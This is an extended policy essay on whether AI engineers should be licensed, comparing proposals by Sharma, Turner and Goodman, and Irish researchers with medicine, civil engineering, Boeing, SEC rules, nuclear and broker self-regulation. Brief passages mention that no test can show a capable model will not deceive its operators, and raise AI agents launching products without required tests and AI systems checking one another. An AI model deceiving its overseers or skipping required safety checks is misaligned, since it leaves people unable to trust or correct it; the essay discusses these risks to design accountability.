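The board would then decide what counts as "AI engineering". Sharma thinks that training a model must count, but she lets the board decide whether compiling the training data or testing the result does too. A board can change this definition more easily than a legislature can. In the essay, the board consists of AI engineers. The article adds members of the public and suggests having as many non-practising engineers as practising ones.

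Sharma would exempt research labs and open-source projects because they do not build products for the public, just as a doctor doing laboratory research is not practising medicine. This exemption leaves a serious gap for the most capable models. A frontier AI developer could train a dangerous model in its research division, and someone could steal or misuse it before there was any product to license.

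Applicants would probably need a degree from an accredited university. Sharma wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics, which very few had when she wrote. The board would decide whether to also require an exam, work experience or continuing education.

The board and professional associations would also write binding guidelines on technical and ethical decisions. Sharma would model them on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research for it, drafting criteria and testing them in practice. She calls existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison.

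Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the guidelines, for example by failing to check training data for privacy violations. A tribunal would investigate and could order training, impose a fine, restrict the engineer to certain kinds of work, or revoke the licence.

Finally, people harmed by an AI system could sue its engineers for malpractice, even if they had never hired those engineers. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, and argues that a licence would also help engineers refuse unsafe orders.

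### When is an engineer negligent?

A malpractice suit depends on the standard of care. Courts hold most people to a standard of reasonable care, which, according to Lawfare, concerns how people should behave, not just how they usually do. A jury can therefore decide that a whole industry has been careless. Courts instead hold professionals such as doctors and lawyers to a customary standard, under which the jury may decide only whether the professional departed from accepted practice in the field. The jury usually needs expert witnesses to explain that practice.

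Suppose an engineer is preparing a chatbot that will answer hospital patients' questions about their medicines. Testing it on dangerous combinations of drugs would cost $20,000. The engineer skips the test to meet a launch date, and the chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two drugs are safe together. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance of such a mistake, that it would do $5 million of harm, and that the test would have caught it.

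Under a reasonable-care standard, the patient's lawyer can argue that the test was worth $50,000 (0.01 × $5 million) and would have cost less than half that. A jury could find the engineer negligent even if no other developer ran such tests.

Under a customary-care standard, that calculation would not decide the case. An engineer who skipped the test has fallen below the standard if most engineers run it or the profession's guidelines require it. The engineer wins if hardly anyone runs it, however cheap it was, and could also win if the field is divided, because the standard protects a minority view that responsible practitioners hold.

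Under either standard, the patient would have to prove that the missing test would have revealed the fault. Sharma thinks engineers should have to keep records of their decisions, as doctors do, which would make this easier to prove. A tribunal could discipline the engineer even if no patient was injured, for example because a nurse spotted the bad advice in time.

Sharma says a standard of customary care would protect diligent engineers, whom jurors might otherwise blame for unavoidable errors. But she also complains that AI engineers cut corners. If a court adopted their current customs as the standard, it would accept the corner-cutting too, so strict written guidelines would have to come first.

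It is also unclear whether a licence would bring engineers under this standard. Sharma thinks courts will refuse to apply it to unlicensed AI engineers. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient. In his view, courts should defer to an occupation's customs if its work requires a lot of judgement, often goes wrong even when done well, and provides something society can't do without. Courts have rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because the engineers had no licence, which supports Sharma's view. But Choi notes that courts have stopped deferring to the customs of architects and engineers, even though both are licensed.

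For now, Choi prefers strict liability for AI to either standard. Whoever built the chatbot would pay for the harm, however careful they had been. One of his reasons is that society could still manage without AI, a claim that was easier to make in 2024 than it is now. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to argue about what other engineers do. It would not identify bad engineers or stop them from working, so it could operate alongside a licence.

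### Regulating the job or the signature

In late 2023, Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, proposed in the Law Gazette that Britain regulate AI professionals according to the function they perform. British regulators already oversee people in finance this way because they have many different backgrounds and job titles. Turner and Goodman define an AI professional as "an individual who develops AI systems in the course of business", which means anyone who does it for pay, including at a non-profit. Separate rules would cover the firms, as in finance.

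This definition would include the paid researchers whom Sharma might exempt, but it does not settle what "develops" means. A large model depends on people who clean data, manage computer chips and write test questions. If they all count, the regulator has a huge workforce to train and monitor. Otherwise, someone must list the functions that count, a job Sharma gives to her board.

Researchers at University College Dublin would license far fewer people. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, suggested a new profession of "AI Architect", whose members would certify AI products much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, proposed that the law require an Architect to sign off certain systems at each stage of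 development and deployment, and again after any substantial change. The Architect would check that the data were sound and make sure that people affected by the system received an honest explanation of its decisions.

Architects would also have to carry insurance. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that 69 of 229 regulated professions in Ireland must do so, and all 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights. AI can affect all three. The survey shows when governments think regulation is worthwhile, but not whether it reduces harm. The researchers suggest testing that by comparing AI projects with and without an Architect.

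| Proposal | Who would need a licence or registration | Who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | Research labs and open-source contributors |
| Turner and Goodman | Anyone paid to develop AI systems | Unpaid developers |
| NiFhaolain and colleagues | The person who signs off certain systems | The rest of the team |

The sign-off model is the closest to how civil engineering already works. In the United States, hundreds of people may help to design a bridge, but only the engineer who authorises the design for submission to the state must have a licence. The state will not approve the drawings without that engineer's signature. A company releasing a general-purpose AI model in the United States generally needs no such approval, so at first an Architect's signature would be optional in practice. NiFhaolain and colleagues sensibly suggest beginning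 with government purchasing. For example, a health service could refuse to buy any diagnostic system that an Architect had not signed.

### What happened to software engineering licences

Texas has licensed engineers since 1937, when the legislature created a board after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private companies. The request for the exemption came mainly from industry, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers (Hadley, 2022, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*). Most software engineers did not need the new licence because they worked for private companies.

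The Texas board asked two professional societies to help it design an exam. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), decided in May 1999 that licensing was "premature" and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 it pulled out of a joint committee that it thought had become too focused on the Texas request. The association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, explained that people would take a licence as an assurance that the holder could produce reliable software, and that the field did not know enough to give that assurance.

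An ACM task force also looked into licensing people who write safety-critical software, such as the code in medical implants. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, which its chairs wrote for Communications of the ACM, lists the practical problems. Nearly all states exempted company employees, so a licence would miss almost everyone who wrote such code. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam that covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing. They also used only multiple-choice questions, which were a poor test of whether someone could design a safe system.

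NCEES, the council that writes licensing exams for American engineers, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013. The Texas board had helped to develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Over the first five sittings, 81 people took the exam, about 16 each time, and another 19 registered for April 2018. The council reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. It announced in 2018 that it would end this one, and held it for the last time in April 2019. IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, partly blamed the general exam, because many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered.

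Hadley finds this record discouraging for anyone who wants to license AI developers. It is good evidence that an optional licence fails when employers don't ask for it, but much weaker evidence against Sharma's plan, which would make the licence compulsory and would not test developers on thermodynamics. Other branches of engineering suggest that demand matters most. In 2001 about 40 percent of civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers, and civil engineers are the ones who most often sign drawings that a state must approve.

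Protecting a job title is not enough either. Every Canadian province and territory restricts who may use the title "software engineer", but NiFhaolain and colleagues report that regulating the work itself has been difficult because it overlaps with ordinary software development.

The most relevant part of this history may be the 1965 exemption, which excused industry's own employees from Texas's compulsory licence for engineers after industry pushed for it. AI companies would have at least as much reason to seek an exemption, and more money to spend on lobbying. Sharma counters, in an interview with Fordham, that American doctors also opposed licensing until patients began suing them in large numbers, and then lobbied for it. If she is right, AI licensing will probably have to wait until lawsuits make going without it worse for developers.

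### Is there enough settled practice?

A licensing board has to know what good work looks like. Critics say that AI is too young for that, and that its engineers proceed by trial and error. Sharma answers that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can begin by banning the worst practices. Engineers already know, for example, that they should understand the statistics behind a model and deliberately try to make it misbehave, a practice called "red-teaming".

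Choi gives this reply some support. Developers can test a finished model on data they held back and measure how often it is wrong. Ordinary software has no equally good test, because a program can fail at any point and no one can check every path through it. He adds that AI models often do worse in real use than in tests, and that attackers can make them behave strangely.

A licence would therefore be most useful for preventing basic mistakes like those in the COVID-19 tools. It would be much less useful against the worst risks from frontier models, because no existing test can show, for example, that a highly capable model will not deceive the people running it. A board could require engineers to look for deception but could not tell them how to rule it out.

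The ACM's fear of false assurance is most serious for these models. Communications of the ACM reported that the ACM's council worried that taking part in licensing would mislead people into thinking that engineers knew how to keep the public safe. Some of the council's advisers had hoped that licensing would help the field mature. Licensing could do that for AI, but perhaps not quickly enough. If experts had started a guide like the psychiatrists' manual when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it also took six years, they would finish in late 2028.

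### Who is the client?

Hadley summarises the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's argument that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) also reports his view that medicine has a shared goal, a long ethical tradition and penalties for misconduct, while AI companies pursue whatever the market demands. The lack of penalties is a poor argument against licensing, since licensing would introduce them.

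Sharma replies that some professions already have duties to strangers. A city hires the engineer who designs a bridge, but the people on the bridge suffer if it collapses. Similarly, investors rely on auditors whom someone else pays.

These comparisons show that a duty to the public is possible, but not who would report a breach. Bars depend on clients and courts to bring them cases. Sharma acknowledges in the Fordham interview that some harm from technology is visible only across large numbers of people, and that the companies hold the data. If a chatbot made its users slightly more depressed, no single user could prove it, and probably none would complain to a tribunal. A board for AI engineers would need inspectors with access to company records, like those who check American auditors.

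### Engineers abroad and barriers at home

AI work moves easily between countries. A company that disliked one country's licensing rules could hire engineers in another, and anyone can download models built abroad by unlicensed people. Several readers of security expert Bruce Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) raised this problem. Schneier himself saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted that it was feasible.

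The best way to stop developers from avoiding licensing by moving abroad is to attach the requirement to the sale. A country with a large market could insist that a licensed person sign off any high-risk system sold there, wherever its developers live. This would not cover free downloads or models that a foreign company never offered for sale. Turner and Goodman argue that high standards would even attract business, as they do for British lawyers and accountants. That may be true of customers who want assurance, such as hospitals, but less so of people looking for the cheapest chatbot.

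Licensing can also keep out people who would do good work. Sharma concedes that some American licences are hard to justify. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Another article in Communications of the ACM warned that licensing could stop leading researchers from advising companies and push universities to teach whatever the exam covered.

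She argues that licensing individuals is at least better for competition than licensing companies, because engineers could take their licences with them and start rival firms. But the founder of a new firm would have no employer to pay for malpractice insurance, and the ACM task force found that premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year even for people with good records.

To keep the board from protecting insiders, Sharma suggests giving it a mixed membership and having a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce its standards. These are good safeguards, but they would make the profession less self-regulating. Although engineers would write most of the rules, a government agency would decide whom to punish.

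An exam is also useful only if some people fail it. The ACM task force pointed out that engineering exams set their pass mark at minimal competence, and doubted that anyone would accept a higher mark in a field short of workers. An exam at that level might have screened out the developers who made basic errors in the COVID-19 tools, but nearly everyone at a frontier AI company would pass it.

### Who is accountable when AI writes the code?

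All three proposals assume people do the engineering. According to the news site Infobae (October 2026), the frontier developer Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. When AI writes nearly all the code, an engineer's job is mainly to assign the work and check the result.

Discipline would not work on Claude, so the accountable practitioner has to be a person. That person could be the engineer who gave Claude the task, the one who approved the result or the manager who set up the process. Under Turner and Goodman's definition, all three might be developing AI systems. A tribunal could then face three people who each believed that someone else had checked the work.

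A sign-off duty would settle who is responsible for an AI product. Sharma draws the principle from the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued that a colleague was responsible for that part. The ethics committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this argument and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. The rule works just as well when an AI system such as Claude did the work, because the signer cannot shift responsibility to the system any more than to a colleague.

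However, making engineers responsible for code does not give them time to check it. If an engineer needs one hour to review a day's code and AI increases the amount tenfold, reviewing it all would take ten hours. Some of the extra code would presumably be routine, and other AI systems could review much of it. But an engineer who relies on them is trusting one AI system to check another, possibly a copy of the same model.

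If nearly every engineer lets AI write and test code without reading it, that becomes customary care, and an engineer who did the same would have a good defence in a malpractice suit. The profession's guidelines would therefore have to require a person to make some checks, even if most engineers had stopped making them.

Whoever signs off on a model would learn more from its test results than from reading more of its code. As Choi explains, developers choose a model's structure and its data, and the training process then produces the model automatically. Someone could read every line of the training code and still not know how the model will answer a question about mixing two drugs.

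A useful sign-off would therefore cover a few facts that one person can confirm, such as which dangerous abilities the company tested for, who ran the tests and which failures remain unexplained. It would not guarantee that the model was safe. But if an engineer certified a test that never took place, a tribunal could prove the statement false from the company's records about as easily as a court can show that a cited case does not exist.

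## Would disciplining engineers change what AI companies do?

Disciplining engineers could make it harder for an AI company to skip a safety test or publish a false report, because the company needs someone to go along with it and that person could refuse. Discipline would have much less effect on whether the company trains or releases a model, because executives decide that and engineers can carry out the decision without breaking any professional rule. Aircraft certification and securities law already impose duties to the public on company employees, but in both fields those duties have been weak where the employer controlled the employee's job and few people enforced the rules.

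### Why a lone refusal fails

The best argument for a profession of AI developers concerns who would replace an engineer who refuses to go along with a company's plans. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a company building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Its developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities, but fixing this may make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example generalises from the experiences of developers who approached the three researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

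Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma: society would be better off if every developer refused, but each developer who refuses faces the consequences alone. They propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI, with a single code of conduct. A company would then gain nothing by firing an engineer for following the code, because any replacement would have to follow it too.

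Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety test so a product can launch on time. Losing the job would cost the engineer $100,000, but the engineer cares enough about the public to give up $150,000 to stop the untested launch.

| The engineer's choice | Someone else will skip the test | Nobody else will skip the test |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse | −$100,000 | +$150,000 |

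If *p* is the chance that the company finds a willing replacement, refusing is worth 150(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 150 − 250*p*, in thousands of dollars, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.6. Engineers will therefore skip the test unless they trust their colleagues to refuse as well.

For this to work, almost everyone must follow the code. Suppose a company can ask 20 qualified people, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of following the code. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), which is still too high for refusal to be worthwhile. If each person's chance of following the code is 99 percent, the figure falls to 18 percent, but it rises to 63 percent if the company can ask 100 people.

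Discipline can deter engineers from skipping the test where solidarity fails, because they could lose their licences. If a licence is worth $2 million in future earnings, a 5 percent chance of losing it costs an engineer $100,000 on average, the same as losing the job. At any higher risk, refusing to skip the test makes sense even for an engineer who is sure to be replaced. But 5 percent would be a high rate for a professional regulator to achieve. In California, only 2.4 percent of the main types of complaint against lawyers led to any discipline, and that figure excludes misconduct that nobody reported.

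The argument also assumes that the replacement needs a licence, which was a reasonable assumption in 2021. Now that AI writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic, a manager might tell an AI agent to prepare the launch without the test. A rule that a licensed person must approve the result would close this gap.

Companies face a similar dilemma, because a company that takes more care than its rivals may lose business to them. Strümke and colleagues think that solving the developers' problem would solve the companies' problem too, since no company could find people to do the unethical work. But a foreign rival with unlicensed engineers could still do it.

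Their main evidence is medicine, where they believe a well-known code lets doctors refuse unethical work without fear. They admit the system is not foolproof and a code for AI might achieve less than they hope. They give no figures on how often doctors refuse or what happens to those who do, so the comparison is a reason to try the idea but doesn't prove that it works.

### Blaming people for what organisations do

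Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, objects that professional codes draw attention to unethical individuals and away from "the collective failure of unethical organisations and business models". Developers can do only what their employers allow. He also points out that there may be no single person who understands a whole AI system, and that a fault can rarely be traced to one person or action.

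Suppose a data team leaves out some records that are expensive to clean, a testing team uses a standard test that happens not to cover the people in those records, and a manager shortens the schedule by a week. Each choice might be acceptable under a professional code, yet the finished system could fail badly for those people. A tribunal looking for a guilty engineer would either find nobody or blame someone unfairly.

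However, Mittelstadt recommends licences for developers of high-risk systems, and finds it odd that society licenses professionals but not the people who build machines to replace their judgement. Strümke and colleagues accept that companies need legal regulation as well, but disagree with him about which matters more. They think companies will look for loopholes in the rules unless developers can refuse, while he thinks developers can't do much unless their companies change.

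A meta-analysis found that merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when they were part of an organisation's culture and someone actively enforced them. A licensing board could enforce a code, but the culture is largely up to the employer.

### Boeing's engineers had a public duty too

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees approve much of a design on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work. They owed a duty to the FAA, as would any replacement Boeing appointed. They are therefore a fair test of the social-dilemma argument, although they did not need an engineering licence.

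Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In September 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that, in a simulator session years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. The committee also reported that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

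The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often the pressure changed a decision. It does show that sharing a duty with colleagues doesn't remove employees' fear of their employer, although the argument for a profession depends on it doing so.

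Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers called him a scapegoat. Punishing him would not have changed Boeing's commercial decision to keep the aircraft similar enough to older 737s that airlines could avoid costly pilot training.

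In December 2020, Congress passed what seems a sensible law, giving the FAA a say in who does this work and making it illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the people doing it. An AI company's licensed engineers would probably need the same protection, because a professional code does little for them when their employer chooses who is bound by it.

### Lawyers who must report up the chain

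After the Enron scandal, Congress told the SEC to set conduct rules for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency. The main rule, which took effect in August 2003, requires a lawyer who finds credible evidence of a serious violation to tell the company's chief legal officer, or that officer and the chief executive. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the audit committee or the full board. In some circumstances, the lawyer is then allowed but not required to tell the SEC.

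Company lawyers are a better comparison for AI engineers than lawyers in private practice, because their employer is usually their only client. They are also licensed, but the rule still limits their duty to report in several ways. Junior lawyers can meet it by telling a supervisor, and it applies only when the evidence is so strong that a prudent lawyer could not reasonably ignore it.

The SEC has extremely rarely used the rule to bring public cases against lawyers for failing to report up the chain. In March 2022 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, criticised how little the agency had done with the rule in almost 20 years. As with low rates of bar discipline, the small number of cases could mean that lawyers comply or that nobody checks. The second explanation seems more likely, because people outside a company normally don't know what its lawyers failed to report.

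Reporting can also end a career. Sanford Wadler, the top lawyer at the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told its audit committee in 2013 that he suspected bribery in China, and the company fired him that year. A jury awarded him about $11 million in 2017, but few engineers could wait four years for that. An appeals court later overturned part of the verdict.

Even if well enforced at an AI company, this rule would only get bad news to the board. That is useful if managers have been hiding something, but the report changes nothing if the board already knows about the risk and lawfully accepts it.

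### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in social media posts that reached more than 100 million people. Mills's *Scoop* (2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to call his warning a publicity stunt.

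Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He was worried about what competition would lead to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A duty to report misconduct would therefore not have required him to report anything.

Neither company immediately commented to Fortune, which noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. He gave a personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade is above 10 percent (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*), and reportedly said that Anthropic has no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit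 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger nevertheless stayed at Anthropic, so two people who agree that the danger is real can disagree about whether to keep working, and no existing professional standard settles which of them is right.

David Robinson did work much closer to what a profession could regulate. He led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and quit after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes an essay of October 3 in which he argued that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken", and did not think the problem was a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices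 and, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), that it slows down when needed.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers he knows feel that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place". This replacement problem is worse than the dilemma in the earlier example, because an engineer with plenty of savings might not mind losing the job but would still stay, for fear that a careless successor would do more harm.

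In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, grants that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in staff leaving, since he is asking people to join efforts like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

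Past departures suggest that leaving one at a time does not stop a company. Fortune (2024) listed many safety researchers who had left OpenAI that year, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led a team working on the control of very capable AI. OpenAI kept releasing models. If everyone Bengio has in mind left in the same month, the outcome might be different, because the company could not replace them quickly. A profession could in theory organise such a joint refusal, but only if its members agreed that the work was wrong, and Hubinger's example shows that they don't.

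### What California already protects

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected whistleblowers whose job at a frontier developer is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that it has broken the law. The same protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

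An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This improves on relying on a code, because the employee does not need colleagues to refuse too.

The law probably covered Robinson's work but may not have covered Coxon's. Deutscher reports that Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and the law's special protection depends on having a risk-related job. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking. Neither law was written to cover a viral post or a magazine essay about a company's culture.

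SB 53 gives employees a right to report but not a duty. A duty could help, as the social-dilemma argument predicts, because an engineer who has to report can tell an angry manager that they had no choice. It could also backfire, because staff who must report whatever they find may prefer not to look. The SEC's experience also suggests that an unenforced duty soon becomes a formality.

A licence would have given Robinson more leverage than a duty to report. California already requires frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. If a licensed person had to sign it, and the profession's rules set a minimum time for testing, someone in his position could refuse to sign a rushed report. The company could fire that person, but the next signatory would face the same rule. The social-dilemma argument is most convincing here because a single person would be responsible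 for signing a specific document.

### Decisions that discipline could reach

Sharma rejects the idea that only boards and executives matter. A hospital's board sets the budget, she argues, but it can't impose a cut that would force doctors to commit malpractice. In her view, a licence would likewise give engineers a "trump card on development decisions".

The hospital comparison works for how a job gets done, but less well for whether to do it at all. A hospital can open a new heart unit or close its maternity ward without asking any doctor to treat a patient badly. Similarly, an AI company can decide to train a model ten times larger, and every engineer on the project can still do careful, well-documented work.

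| Decision | Who usually makes it | Could discipline reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required test | An engineer or team leader | Yes, if records show whether the test took place |
| Reporting a test that never happened, or hiding a bad result | Whoever writes or signs the report | Yes |
| Giving testers two days instead of two weeks | A manager | Partly, if a licensed person can refuse to sign |
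| Training a more capable model | Executives and the board | No |
| Releasing a model despite risks that staff reported accurately | Executives and the board | No, unless the law requires a licensed person's approval |

Discipline works best against false reports, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that engineers should not invent test results. Engineers who skip tests are nearly as easy to discipline, provided the profession has specified which tests it requires.

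Requiring a licensed engineer's approval for every release would extend discipline further, but it would also change what the licence is for. The engineer would have to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product, rather than confirm facts. Engineers have no special authority to make that choice. Strümke and colleagues themselves say developers should not be at the centre of decisions about what is ethical, and want everyone with a stake in the system to take part.

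Accurate test reports can still affect whether a company releases a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026). If the testers had overstated how well it did, managers might have released it. But OpenAI set those standards itself, and its managers could have lowered them without any engineer breaking a professional rule.

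## Could AI companies police one another?

AI companies could inspect one another, but this would probably work only if the law required them to take part and someone outside the industry punished those that ignored the findings. Regulating the company avoids the main weakness of disciplining engineers, because it reaches the executives who decide what to train and release. In a self-regulatory body, members agree on standards, check whether each member meets them, and penalise those that don't. American nuclear plants and stockbrokers have bodies like this, backed by real enforcement power. The chemical industry tried one without penalties, and it did not reduce pollution.

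### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The chief executives of American nuclear utilities decided they could respond better together than separately, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. According to Reliabilityweb, they did so before a presidential commission had released its final report on the accident.

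They had good reason to hurry, because another accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country, including the well-run ones. They also had money at stake in each other's mistakes. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that the federal Price-Anderson Act effectively made the plants one another's insurers.

INPO collects operating data from its members and sends teams to review and rate their plants. INPO executive Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the data range from the performance of single components to the number of incidents. If a review or the monitoring reveals a serious enough gap, INPO writes it up as something the plant must improve.

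INPO takes its findings to the people who control the plants' budgets. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, say that INPO briefs chief executives alongside their managers and holds an annual conference that every chief executive attends. Chief executives and other senior managers also make up INPO's board. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has called this an unusual step, since the industry oversees INPO but also gave it ample authority to press individual members for change.

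Insurers make INPO's standards harder to ignore. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers consult them when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. INPO membership is voluntary, but Devanney thinks a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it.

The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, which INPO cannot. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The paper cites the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and judged it highly successful, but described the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

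### Has INPO made nuclear power safer?

The United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to Camacho. In 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found that it reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full output. Place estimates that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so avoiding shutdowns in this industry serves both safety and profit.

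This record is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But he has also cited the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections, which gives him a reason to praise it.

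Newer companies are less keen to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was "too early" to commit fully. If the NRC cuts inspections because the industry polices itself, and start-ups stay out of INPO, the least experienced operators could get the least scrutiny.

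Others have seen INPO as an addition to government regulation, not a replacement for it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### Brokers who can lose their licence

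The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) licenses American stockbrokers and supervises the firms they work for. It is a private non-profit body, but federal law gives it this job and the SEC oversees it. FINRA enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules, and can discipline both firms and individuals (FINRA, *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*).

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
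|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |
| Fines and surrendered profits, $ million | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Compensation to customers, $ million | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |

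Over the five years FINRA barred 1,102 people and expelled 19 firms, or about 58 people for every firm. Some of the gap is natural because there are far more brokers than firms. Expelling a large firm would also disrupt its customers, and a regulator of frontier AI developers would face the same problem if thousands of businesses depended on a company's models. The regulator would need penalties between a small fine and closure, such as a ban on releasing new models until the company fixed a fault.

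Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too harsh or too lenient. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back. It also quotes an analysis describing "a significant reining-in" of enforcement in 2025. Both complaints could be true if FINRA brings fewer cases but still targets firms that can't easily fight back.

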